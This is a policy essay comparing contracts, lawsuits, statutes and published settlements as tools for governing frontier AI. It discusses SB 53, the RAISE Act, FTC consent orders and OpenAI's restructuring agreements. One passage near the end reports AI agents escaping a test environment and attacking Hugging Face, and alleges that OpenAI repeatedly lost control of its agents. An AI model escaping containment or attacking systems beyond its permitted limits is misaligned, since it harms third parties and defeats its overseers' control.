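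But a company that can easily fix a bad rule can also drop a good one when it becomes expensive. *Adapting Financial Regulation’s Institutional Model for Frontier AI* reports that Anthropic abandoned a leading safety guarantee for new models, and attributes the decision to competition. In Ball's scheme, a developer could not weaken the standard alone because the private regulator controls it, but a developer can weaken a purely voluntary commitment on its own. *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) criticizes the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which leading AI companies signed at the White House in the fall of 2026, for leaving them free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

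Trial and error also assumes that people can recover from the errors. In his essay, Ball compares much of AI policy to a debate about environmental permits aboard a spaceship carrying the first colonists to Mars. A reader commented that permits would become urgent if somebody planned to pour toxic chemicals into the colony's water. Being able to amend an agreement quickly makes little difference when a mistake could cause irreversible harm.

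### A testing protocol that lasts six months

Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. Suppose that in January a developer and a testing body agree on a protocol. Testers will type 500 dangerous requests into a chat window, and the developer may release the model if it refuses at least 490. In July the developer finishes a model that works mainly as an agent, spending hours on a task with a web browser and programming tools. It refuses all 500 requests, but this reveals very little about what it might do in the middle of a long task.

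If the protocol is part of a contract, specialists on both sides could write a better test and sign an amendment within weeks. But both sides have to agree, and the developer might ask for a shorter testing period in exchange. If the contract is confidential, nobody else will hear about the trade. If the talks fail, the old test still applies, and the developer can release the agent without breaking its promise.

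If the protocol is a regulation, the agency must normally repeat the whole rulemaking process. This can easily take more than a year, and by then the new test may be obsolete too. A well-designed regulation would avoid much of the delay by stating only the result it requires, such as that a model must not enable an amateur to break into a bank's network. Hadfield and Freedman, in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance*, favor this approach, with licensed private organizations designing and running the tests. (Freedman is the chief executive of Fathom, and Gillian Hadfield's earlier work inspired Ball's proposal.)

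A court would probably never write a protocol. It might rule in a negligence case that a developer had been careful enough because it ran the usual chat test. The court could not update that ruling in July without a new lawsuit, which might take as long as the Ross case did. But the ruling would adapt better than the contract in one respect, because the underlying duty is to take reasonable care. A developer that relied on a useless test in July would already risk losing a lawsuit, without any revision to the rule. However, the developer would have to guess which new test would satisfy a jury.

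Ball's private regulators could rewrite the test in July without the developer's consent. But he would have them audit each developer only once a year, so an agent released in August might go unchecked for months.

The contract is therefore the quickest of the three to revise when both sides want a better test, but it may be the hardest to improve when the developer is happy with the old one.

### Candor and the Cato Institute's reservations

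The last argument is that companies reveal more to those they trust. A developer that finds a dangerous flaw in its model might want to warn rivals whose models may have the same flaw. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that joint testing and shared information could reduce catastrophic risks, but companies may hold back for fear of antitrust investigations. They may also fear that an aggressive regulator would use their disclosures against them. Ball therefore wants a neutral go-between and cites the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025.

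This is a good reason to keep some company disclosures confidential, such as trade secrets and unfixed flaws. It is a much weaker reason to hide the rules themselves, because a developer can report a flaw in confidence under a published testing framework.

Juan Londoño, a Cato policy analyst who generally favors light regulation, made a similar distinction in August 2026, after reports that the White House would not publish its framework for voluntary testing. The Cato Institute's *Cato’s Londoño* (2026) quotes his objection that testing is supposed to reassure people that a model is safe, which secret tests with secret results can't do. He also asked whether a company that made a false safety claim but passed the government's review would still be liable for the damage.

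Londoño nonetheless supports industry rules. In May, he warned in the *Washington Examiner* that rigid rules could stifle AI before people understood its benefits, but added that a light touch did not mean doing nothing. In October, Londoño (2026) described the White House document in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a path toward a standard for self-regulation and "in many ways a positive step", though one that left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

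Four days earlier, in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, Londoño (2026) had also made a case for legislation. He thought a federal framework could help both consumers and industry if it were a single statute overriding state laws, because a patchwork of state rules is costly and confusing. How well that fits with self-regulation depends on what the statute requires. If Congress overrode the states but required little of developers, the companies' own agreements would supply most of the remaining rules on frontier AI, and people outside those agreements would have fewer ways to challenge them.

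## The case that legislatures should decide, not contracts or courts

Supporters of legislation don't think private agreements should set general rules on AI, and they don't think lawsuits are much better. If an army wants to use AI to search its own citizens' messages, a contract with one vendor settles the matter only for that vendor's model, and a court has to wait for a lawsuit. A statute can settle it in advance for every agency and every vendor, and the legislators who vote for it have to defend their votes at the next election. A legislature can also set up an office, pay its staff and demand reports from companies that nobody has accused of anything, none of which a judge can do.

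### Regulation by contract

Much of American policy on military AI now comes from deals between the Pentagon and individual vendors. In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman (2026), who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, calls this "regulation by contract" and thinks it badly inadequate. A contract binds only the parties that sign it, so an agency that dislikes one vendor's limits can look for a vendor without any. Tillipman quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, telling his staff that at least one competitor would in effect offer to do whatever the government wanted.

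The parties can also rewrite a contract without public debate. OpenAI negotiated a Pentagon deal in a few days in February 2026, and by March 2 Altman had announced on social media new wording about domestic surveillance. Employees and users had protested, so the public had some influence. But no vote or formal legal review prompted the change, and outsiders could react only to the terms OpenAI chose to disclose.

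Tillipman's deeper objection is that procurement law exists to help the government buy things. Under a standard contract, the government can cancel at any time or order changes. A vendor that thinks the government has broken the terms must normally keep working and claim compensation later. That is a sensible way to handle a disputed invoice, but it does little about an illegal search, because paying the vendor months later doesn't help the person whose messages the agency read. An other transaction agreement may lack even these procedures unless the parties wrote them in.

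An "any lawful use" clause, which lets the government use an AI system for anything the law permits, makes this worse. The Constitution and the surveillance statutes apply regardless of the contract, but in practice the agency is the first to decide what they mean for a new technology.

Tillipman admits that vendors have one advantage. A company that runs the model on its own servers may be able to block a forbidden use as it happens, while contract remedies and most statutory ones come after the fact. She doubts that this protection will last, because the Pentagon's AI strategy calls for models without such restrictions. She wants answers from both "Congress and the courts". Those roles are compatible, because a judge can do more with a clear statute than with a constitutional amendment alone.

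### Official discretion and favored firms

Voluntary schemes can leave officials even freer than contracts do. Under the June 2026 executive order on reviewing new models, developers and officials together choose "trusted partners" who get each model early. J. Benton Heath notes in Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* that the order doesn't define a trusted partner or limit how long the early access lasts. The order directs agencies to design the scheme with AI developers and mentions no other group. Heath expects the leading companies to use such a scheme to borrow the government's authority and keep out smaller rivals. Within a day of the order, one law firm was urging companies to approach the agencies and position themselves for selection.

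Heath wrote soon after the order appeared, so this is a prediction, and Heath concedes that the order may come to nothing. Heath also doesn't support just any statute, and thinks that making the same process compulsory would entrench the big companies further. The problem is discretion, and a statute can give officials a lot of it. In June 2026 officials used export controls, which rest on a statute, to make Anthropic withdraw its newest models. Two free-market analysts, Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, criticized such interventions as "arbitrary, unexplained", according to R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation*. A new law would meet Heath's objection only if it set public criteria and required officials to explain their choices.

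### When a vendor sets limits on the government

Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law*, Harvard law student Gantt (2026) agrees with both limits but thinks Anthropic should not have been the one to set them. Gantt uses the term "reverse regulation" for private companies dictating how public institutions may use a critical technology. Voters didn't elect Anthropic's leaders and can't remove them, and a new chief executive could quietly drop the limits. The company probably couldn't see what the military did with Claude on some classified systems. Gantt also expects that judges would be very reluctant to stop a president from using AI in military operations.

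Comparing a vendor's conditions to lawmaking goes too far. Anthropic set conditions on its own product, and OpenAI announced its deal within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. A vendor's conditions amount to public policy only when the government can't easily replace the vendor.

Gantt's more original claim is that good private limits can do harm by making public ones less likely. If the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's terms, Congress would have held no hearing or vote, and voters would have learned less about what the administration wanted to do. Some people reply that Congress is too dysfunctional to wait for. Gantt answers that false security is more dangerous than a visible gap, and cites the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress passed in 1978 after a Senate inquiry exposed domestic spying by the CIA and the FBI, and amended in 2008 after revelations about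 the National Security Agency.

This precedent is mixed, because public outrage led to legislation, but not always to the kind Gantt has in mind. The 2008 amendments also authorized a good deal of surveillance without individual warrants and gave immunity from lawsuits to telephone companies that had helped the agency.

### How a promise to publish became a legal duty

The history of safety frameworks counts against Gantt's claim. In a safety framework, a developer describes which catastrophic dangers it tests for, which results count as dangerous, and what it will do if it gets them. Some developers published one on their own initiative, and sixteen companies promised to at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

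California then made these frameworks compulsory. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) recounts that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 but signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025. In the law's text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, legislators found that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. The voluntary practice gave legislators a model to copy but had not removed the pressure for a law.

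SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies in full to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models above a set amount of computation. They must publish a framework, comply with it, review it every year, and summarize their risk assessments when they release a new model. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, and employees who suffer retaliation for reporting problems can sue, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. The penalty clause covers a developer that fails to follow its own framework, as shown in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026).

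Imagine again a company that promises to test every new model for 30 days and then releases one after five. California can now sue the company if the promise is in its framework. But the company could lawfully shorten the test to five days, as long as it published the revised framework and a justification within 30 days of the change. SB 53 requires developers to follow their current policy and publicly justify changes to it, but it doesn't set a level of safety.

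The law also covers only catastrophic risk, which it defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so the law does not address the military uses that concern Tillipman and Gantt.

New York's RAISE Act contains nearly the same duty. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it closer to California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The attorney general can then seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, but the amended text (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*) gives private citizens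 no right to sue. The act also creates a supervisory office, which the large developers will pay for. A May 2026 bill would have this office set minimum standards for frameworks (New York State Senate, 2026), which would fill the main gap in California's approach.

The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, roughly those that could cause large-scale harm. A Code of Practice from July 2025 explains how to comply, and developers that sign its safety chapter agree to write a safety framework and send it to the European Commission's AI Office. Signing is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must still show that they meet the Act's requirements.

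The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with €10 billion in turnover could be fined up to €300 million. The Act also sets a lower threshold than California, presuming systemic risk at a tenth of the computation (DLA Piper, 2025). But unlike in California, developers disclose mainly to regulators and not to the public (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025).

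| | Voluntary framework | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | No legal force of its own | In force since January 1, 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Enforceable since August 2, 2026 |
| Who sees the framework | Whoever the company chooses | The public, apart from redactions | The public, apart from redactions | The AI Office; the public may get a summary |
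| Who can enforce it | No one directly | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |
| Maximum fine | None | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California thus gives outsiders more to read and criticize, while the European Union can impose a penalty that a large company would notice.

### The bill that one senator blocked

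Congress had passed nothing comparable by the fall of 2026, even though technology executives were asking for regulation, according to PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). On September 29, the day of the Ross ruling, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a bill creating an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. The bill would have required developers of frontier models to give the board access at least 45 days before release and to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

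Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, blocked Warner's request for unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill without a recorded vote unless a senator objects. John Kennedy, a Republican, had tried the same procedure earlier that month for his AI Emergency Button Act and also failed, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Because a single objection is enough to stop a bill this way, neither episode is good evidence of how many senators would vote for mandatory reviews.

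Cruz thought the bill gave too much power to the board and the department, and wanted a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal standard to deal with the variety of state laws, and warned against a rushed or closed legislative process. He was at least partly right about the process, since Warner's bill didn't have a number yet, and passing it this way would have skipped the amendments and recorded votes that are supposed to make a statute more legitimate than a contract.

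Cruz had also been pursuing a slower route, negotiating a different bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that those talks had stalled too and that no committee would act before the November election.

On the day Cruz blocked the bill, the heads of leading AI companies were at the White House to sign the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, promoted the industry's statement of principles and didn't commit to any legislation. This supports Gantt's worry better than the surveillance example does, because a leading legislator pointed to a private pledge when reporters might have expected a plan for a law. But the pledge may have been more an excuse for not legislating than the cause, since two weeks earlier Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from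 erecting guardrails* (2026) had already described President Trump as opposed to regulation.

Brian Schatz, a Democrat who co-sponsored Warner's bill, asked whether companies heading for the largest stock offerings in history would really restrain themselves at their shareholders' expense. The question is fair, but raising it is not enough to pass a bill in a divided Senate.

### Delay, lobbying and technical ignorance

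State legislatures have moved faster. California passed SB 53 about a year after Newsom vetoed its predecessor. BillTrack50's *NY S06953* (2025) dates the introduction of New York's RAISE Act to March 2025, and the act will take effect 21 months later. That is slower than OpenAI's Pentagon contract, which Altman later admitted the company had rushed, but faster than the Ross case, with its more than six years of litigation.

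Lobbying is a more serious problem. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul proposed scaling it back after the technology industry lobbied against it (Ha, 2025, *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*). The amendments cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. An analysis by the California Legislature lists a similar cut to the maximum penalty in SB 53, from $10 million to $1 million, and a change that moved risk assessments of models in internal use out of public view. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a developer just above the $500 million revenue threshold, and a much smaller share for the largest companies.

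Technology companies do sometimes lose in Congress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from Trump's tax bill. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) describes the ban as the top priority of companies including Microsoft and Meta. An attempt to add a similar measure to a defense bill failed that December, as Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) had indicated it would.

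Defenders of legislation can also point out that these fights, unlike confidential contracts, left a public record. Anyone can compare the two versions of the RAISE Act and ask Hochul why the penalties fell.

Congress can still override state AI laws, however. A House draft in June 2026 would have done so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By September, Senate negotiators were working on a more balanced draft that would override state laws but also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

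Lawmakers may also write rules they don't understand well enough, such as the computation thresholds that Ball criticized for missing reasoning models. SB 53 partly solves this problem by also counting the computation used in later training. From 2027, a state agency must recommend updates to the definitions every year, though the legislature would still have to adopt them.

A U.S. Senate draft (2026) that Warner published in July instead defines a frontier model by its ability to perform dangerous tasks. This definition should stay useful longer, but a developer might not know before training a model whether the law would apply to it.

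Legislators can leave technical judgments to specialists too. Under *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill drafted in July, licensed outside bodies would assess the frameworks of the largest developers. This is close to Ball's idea of private regulators, and it suggests that legislation and private expertise are less opposed than either side sometimes implies.

### Requiring consent for particular uses

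Rules for developers don't settle what governments may do with AI. In *Trump’s Anthropic Ban Is Lawless. Congress Must Respond with a Law* (Berkman Klein Center, 2026), Alan Raul responded to the Pentagon dispute by calling for a national policy on transformative AI, particularly in the military. Such a policy could require agencies to get the legislature's approval before using AI for certain listed purposes, such as analyzing citizens' communications in bulk or selecting targets without human review.

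Some American cities already have a similar rule for surveillance equipment. Since 2019, San Francisco's departments have generally needed approval from the city's elected Board of Supervisors to acquire it. In 2024 the city loosened the rule for the police by public vote, and they can now try out new technology before getting approval.

A consent requirement would deal with two of the objections. Legislators wouldn't need to know how a model works to decide whether the army should use it to read citizens' messages. And if Congress couldn't agree, an agency would have to wait, whereas at present it may go ahead with anything that existing law allows.

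Congress would first have to pass the requirement, probably over the objections of a president who would lose power. Congress might then hold up useful projects because its members couldn't agree. Many military uses are also classified, so a few legislators might have to approve them in a closed session. Officials would then answer to elected representatives, but the public still couldn't read their reasons.

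## The case for published agreements under public supervision

Officials can negotiate an agreement with a company when they can't wait for a legislative majority to pass a statute, or for two sides willing to litigate to the end to produce a precedent. A middle view is that such an agreement can serve much of the same purpose as a precedent if its text is public, so that other companies can follow it and critics can attack it, and if an official has the power to enforce it and must answer for how they use that power. The enforcer is sometimes a judge, as in the class settlement between authors and Anthropic in *Bartz*, but is often an agency or a state attorney general.

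### How consent orders became guidance

The United States has no general federal privacy statute for businesses. In the late 1990s, after companies had begun posting privacy policies online, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) started bringing cases against those that broke their own policies. It relied on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Solove and Hartzog (2014), in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy*, counted more than 170 privacy complaints brought by the FTC. The FTC had settled or dropped virtually all of them, and only one had led to a judicial opinion.

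A consent order legally binds only the company that signs it, but privacy lawyers studied these orders much as they would court decisions. The Commission publishes its complaint with the order. Other companies learn from the complaint what conduct the Commission considers illegal, and from the order what it may regard as good practice. Law firms send clients a detailed analysis, and the more careful clients change what they do before the Commission acts against them. Commission staff also cited earlier orders in internal memos proposing new cases, and the orders rarely contradicted each other. Solove and Hartzog conclude that the orders work like common law, which judges build up case by case.

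Former officials said the Commission intended this. It could pursue only a small fraction of offenders, so it chose cases to send a message to the rest. Writing general rules under Section 5 was hardly an alternative, because the procedure was so burdensome that by 2010 the Commission had not used it for 32 years.

Solove and Hartzog suspect that companies feared the long supervision under the orders more than the fines. Of the 154 orders they examined, 86 had terms that lasted twenty years, and companies accused of poor security often had to let an outside professional assess them every two years. The Commission generally can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, only for breaking an order the company has already accepted. In 2012 Google paid $22.5 million for breaking its order, after taking in $37.9 billion the year before.

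That supervision could be weaker than it sounds. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, distinguishes an audit, which tests a company against criteria fixed in advance, from an assessment, which certifies that the company meets a standard it set for itself. The orders against Google and Facebook called for assessments, so anyone who read them could learn that somebody would check the companies, but not how demanding the check would be.

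The Commission writes back to outsiders who comment on a proposed order. Solove and Hartzog compare these comments to the briefs that outsiders file in appeals courts. The comparison is generous, since the investigation is often secret and the company has already signed by the time anyone can comment.

### Deleting a model along with its data

The FTC's main remedy for AI models trained on wrongly obtained data developed this way, one order at a time. Its privacy orders had long required companies to delete such data. But a company that has trained a model on people's photographs can delete them all and keep most of what it gained, because the model still works without them.

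In January 2021 the Commission announced a settlement with Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever, and made the order final that May. According to the complaint, Everalbum told users that it would not apply face recognition to their photos unless they turned the feature on. For most users it was on by default, and they couldn't turn it off. The company also combined millions of faces from users' photos with public datasets to develop face recognition for business customers.

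The order required Everalbum to delete the photos and videos of people who had deactivated their accounts, as well as the face embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a person's facial features) of users who had not expressly agreed to their use. The company also had to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with users' images.

Later orders extended the remedy to other kinds of wrongdoing. In 2022 the company formerly called Weight Watchers agreed to delete algorithms built with data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without parental permission. In 2023 Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera business, agreed to delete models built from customers' videos that its staff had allegedly reviewed unlawfully.

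The Rite Aid order followed in December 2023. The Commission alleged that the pharmacy chain had used face recognition to spot suspected shoplifters without reasonable safeguards, and that employees had followed or accused innocent customers as a result. Rite Aid agreed not to use face recognition for surveillance for five years. It also agreed to delete the images it had collected and any models or algorithms developed from them, and to tell outside companies that held such material to delete it too.

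Everalbum had broken a promise, whereas Rite Aid had carelessly used a system on shoppers it had promised nothing. By 2024, a lawyer who had read both orders could warn a client that it might have to delete its model even if its privacy policy was honest.

In all four cases the company had agreed to the remedy, so no judge had to decide whether the law allowed it. Deletion probably did Rite Aid little harm, since it had stopped using the technology in 2020. A developer that had spent hundreds of millions of dollars training a model would have a much stronger reason to fight, especially if only a small part of the training data was tainted, and the orders are poor evidence of who would win.

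### The end of the Rytr order

How long this guidance lasts depends partly on who runs the agency. In September 2024 the Commission accused Rytr, which sells an AI writing assistant, of offering a tool that could produce large numbers of customer reviews without regard for accuracy. Rytr agreed to stop offering any service that generates reviews. The Commission approved the resulting order on December 16, 2024, over the dissents of Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak.

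By the next year Ferguson was chairman, and the White House, in its AI Action Plan, had told the Commission to review its past orders and seek to change any that unduly burdened AI innovation. The Commission set the Rytr order aside on December 22, 2025, in what Inside Privacy called its first action under that instruction. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) reported that the Commission had also found fault with the original complaint.

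The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* gives its reasons in detail. The complaint showed that some users had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews, but never alleged that anyone had published a false one. It also acknowledged that the tool had a legitimate use, writing first drafts for customers to edit. Ferguson had argued in his dissent that the same theory would condemn anyone who makes pencils or printers. Because Rytr consented, the Commission could skip the formal notice and the usual 30 days for a company to respond.

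An appeals court's precedent would have been much harder to undo. The only company bound by this order was happy to lose it, and the document lists just two commissioners.

Because the 2024 complaint and the 2025 order were both published, anyone can still compare them and decide which set of commissioners had the better argument. But any business that redesigned its own review tool to match the Rytr order spent money on a rule that lasted about a year.

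### OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most work as well as people can, benefits all of humanity. In December 2024 it proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. The nonprofit would no longer control the business.

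Two elected officials could have challenged this plan. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, supervises charitable assets in that state. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), but Jennings answers to the voters of a state of about a million people.

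Jennings and Bonta both accepted a revised plan in October 2025. Jennings had spent more than a year on her review and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser. Bonta described a year and a half of investigation and "extensive negotiations" in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025).

The California Attorney General's Office (2025) set out its conditions in a memorandum of understanding dated October 27. Disputes under it go to a San Francisco court and neither side can end it alone, whereas memoranda are often too loose to enforce. Delaware issued a statement of no objection the next day with largely the same conditions.

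Both states published their terms, and critics examined them closely. In its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), signed by a former OpenAI employee and several legal and policy advocates, Not For Private Gain judged the result a substantial improvement on the original plan but still contrary to the charitable mission. The table lists the main requirements alongside the gaps these critics found.

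| Subject | What the agreements require | What the critics found missing |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the company | The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them | Other shareholders can remove some directors too |
| Purpose | On safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission, not profit | The rule doesn't explicitly cover other conflicts, such as lobbying |
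| Safety committee | A nonprofit committee can stop a model's release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds allow it | An unpublished document defines its full powers, and nothing explicitly requires it to record its reasons |
| Overlapping boards | Within a year, two nonprofit directors must stay off the company's board | The other directors can serve on both |
| Independent directors | They must form a majority of the company's board | That board decides who counts as independent |
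| OpenAI's charter | The company adopts its principles | The promise to stop competing with a safer rival and help it is not in the company's certificate of incorporation |

The first gap shows why the exact text matters, since a summary could easily have hidden it. The memorandum gives the nonprofit "sole" power to appoint directors but only "the power" to remove them. Not For Private Gain found the explanation in the company's certificate of incorporation, which is also public. Shareholders can remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote.

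The critics could not check everything, because OpenAI had not published all the documents. It had not released the September 2024 resolution on the safety committee's powers, although the memorandum quotes from it. A separate contract gives the committee its right to approve safety decisions, and OpenAI must send that contract to Bonta but does not have to publish it. OpenAI also withheld the full terms of a warrant that will give the nonprofit more shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Without those terms, outsiders can't tell whether the nonprofit got a fair deal, even though they know it received 26 percent of the company, worth about $130 billion. The critics also worried that the warrant would tempt the nonprofit to favor speed over caution.

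CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that other opponents, a coalition of more than 60 California nonprofits, had asked for OpenAI's assets to go to an independent charity. Their model was Blue Cross of California, which gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations after moving its assets into a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the control held by OpenAI's nonprofit was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

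Only the signatories can enforce the memorandum. A ChatGPT user who believes the safety committee approved a dangerous model can complain to Bonta but can't sue under the agreement. The agreement does let Bonta monitor OpenAI in ways an ordinary litigant couldn't. Senior company executives must be available to meet his office every quarter, and the nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or of the company's mission. He can hire experts to review such changes at the nonprofit's expense.

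The memorandum also disclaims any effect on other transactions or lawsuits, so it formally sets no precedent. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation nonetheless told CalMatters that it could set a precedent for start-ups to evade taxes. She was using the word loosely, but her point resembles Solove and Hartzog's finding that people copy a published deal whether or not it binds them.

### The agreements after one year

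In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The safety committee is best known for its power to halt a release, which was of little use here because OpenAI had not released the models. Its broader authority over how OpenAI develops models could have covered the tests.

That September the nonprofit appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to its 11-member board. He became the second member who sits only on that board. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the year, counts this as meeting the minimum about six weeks before the deadline.

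On November 2, Baker (2026) reported in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* that Jennings's office had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena. Two weeks later Bonta sued, accusing the company of stonewalling his investigation, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names as defendants both the company and the nonprofit that is supposed to oversee it. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

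The laws cited on the complaint's first page cover unfair competition and public nuisance. They apply to businesses whether or not they have signed an agreement, so Bonta did not need the memorandum to sue. If his allegations are right, the regular meetings that were supposed to give his office timely information did not provide enough of it. The agreement may still have helped indirectly by giving his office a standing reason to follow OpenAI closely.

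### What Musk v. OpenAI left undecided

Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, had asked a federal court in Oakland, California, to decide much the same question, whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose by turning into a business. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the conversion while the case went on. She wrote that it was "a toss-up" whether a charitable trust existed, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*.

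OpenAI argued that Musk had sued too late. Judge Gonzalez Rogers declined to dismiss the case on that ground before trial because the two sides disagreed about when any breach had happened, according to the Daily Journal. After three weeks of testimony, the jury took two hours to find that Musk had missed the three-year time limit, Fortune (2026) reported on May 18. The jury was advisory, DW noted, but the judge accepted its finding and dismissed the claims.

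The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had broken its duties as a charity or what control a nonprofit must keep over a business it creates. Musk promised to appeal (Washington Examiner, *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*), but even if he won on the time limit, that would probably only revive the case.

This result is awkward for anyone who prefers rulings to agreements. The parties went to trial, as Fiss would have wanted, yet the next nonprofit that wants to become a business will learn more from the two attorneys general than from the court. The trial did make new evidence public, and a member of the coalition of California nonprofits cited it in a statement from the Economic Security Project urging Bonta to revisit the agreement before OpenAI sold shares to the public. Bonta can't cancel the agreement alone, but his promise not to object depended on OpenAI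 having given him accurate and complete information.

### A nationwide limit from a private lawsuit

Private plaintiffs can sometimes win a published rule without an agency's help. Clearview AI copied billions of photographs from the internet and sold a service, used mainly by police, that identifies people by their faces. In May 2020 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and several other groups sued the company under an Illinois statute that requires companies to get consent before collecting a person's faceprint.

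The two sides filed a settlement in a Chicago court in May 2022. Clearview admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to permanently stop giving most private companies and individuals across the United States access to its faceprint database. It also agreed not to sell access to Illinois state and local agencies, including the police, for five years.

Illinois legislators could not have banned such sales in Texas or Ohio, but their statute gave the plaintiffs enough bargaining power to obtain a ban there. People in those states had no say in the statute or the negotiations, though few of them are likely to object to the added protection. Police in other states and federal agencies could still buy the service, and the five-year terms expire in 2027. No agency monitors the agreement, so the plaintiffs would have to notice a violation themselves and go back to court.

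Unlike most FTC settlements, the Clearview settlement also came after a court had examined part of the legal theory against the company. In August 2021, nine months before the settlement, the judge rejected Clearview's argument that the First Amendment protected its collection of faceprints and let the lawsuit proceed.

### When no judge has tested the theory

The most serious objection to consent orders is that an agency can use them to make law that no court would accept. A company can settle cheaply without admitting anything, whereas fighting may take years and bring bad publicity. Chris Wolf, a privacy lawyer quoted by Solove and Hartzog, thinks companies frequently settle cases they might have won. Michael Scott, another critic they quote, complained that the data security cases seemed almost random and gave companies little guidance. Rybnicek and Wright, then an FTC commissioner, made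 a related argument about unfair competition in *Defining Section 5 of the FTC Act* (2014). They called for formal guidelines because they thought the case-by-case method had failed.

Rytr is a good example for these critics. It accepted a ban, and a year later the Commission decided that the complaint had not described a violation. But commissioners made that decision too, so no court has yet ruled on the theory.

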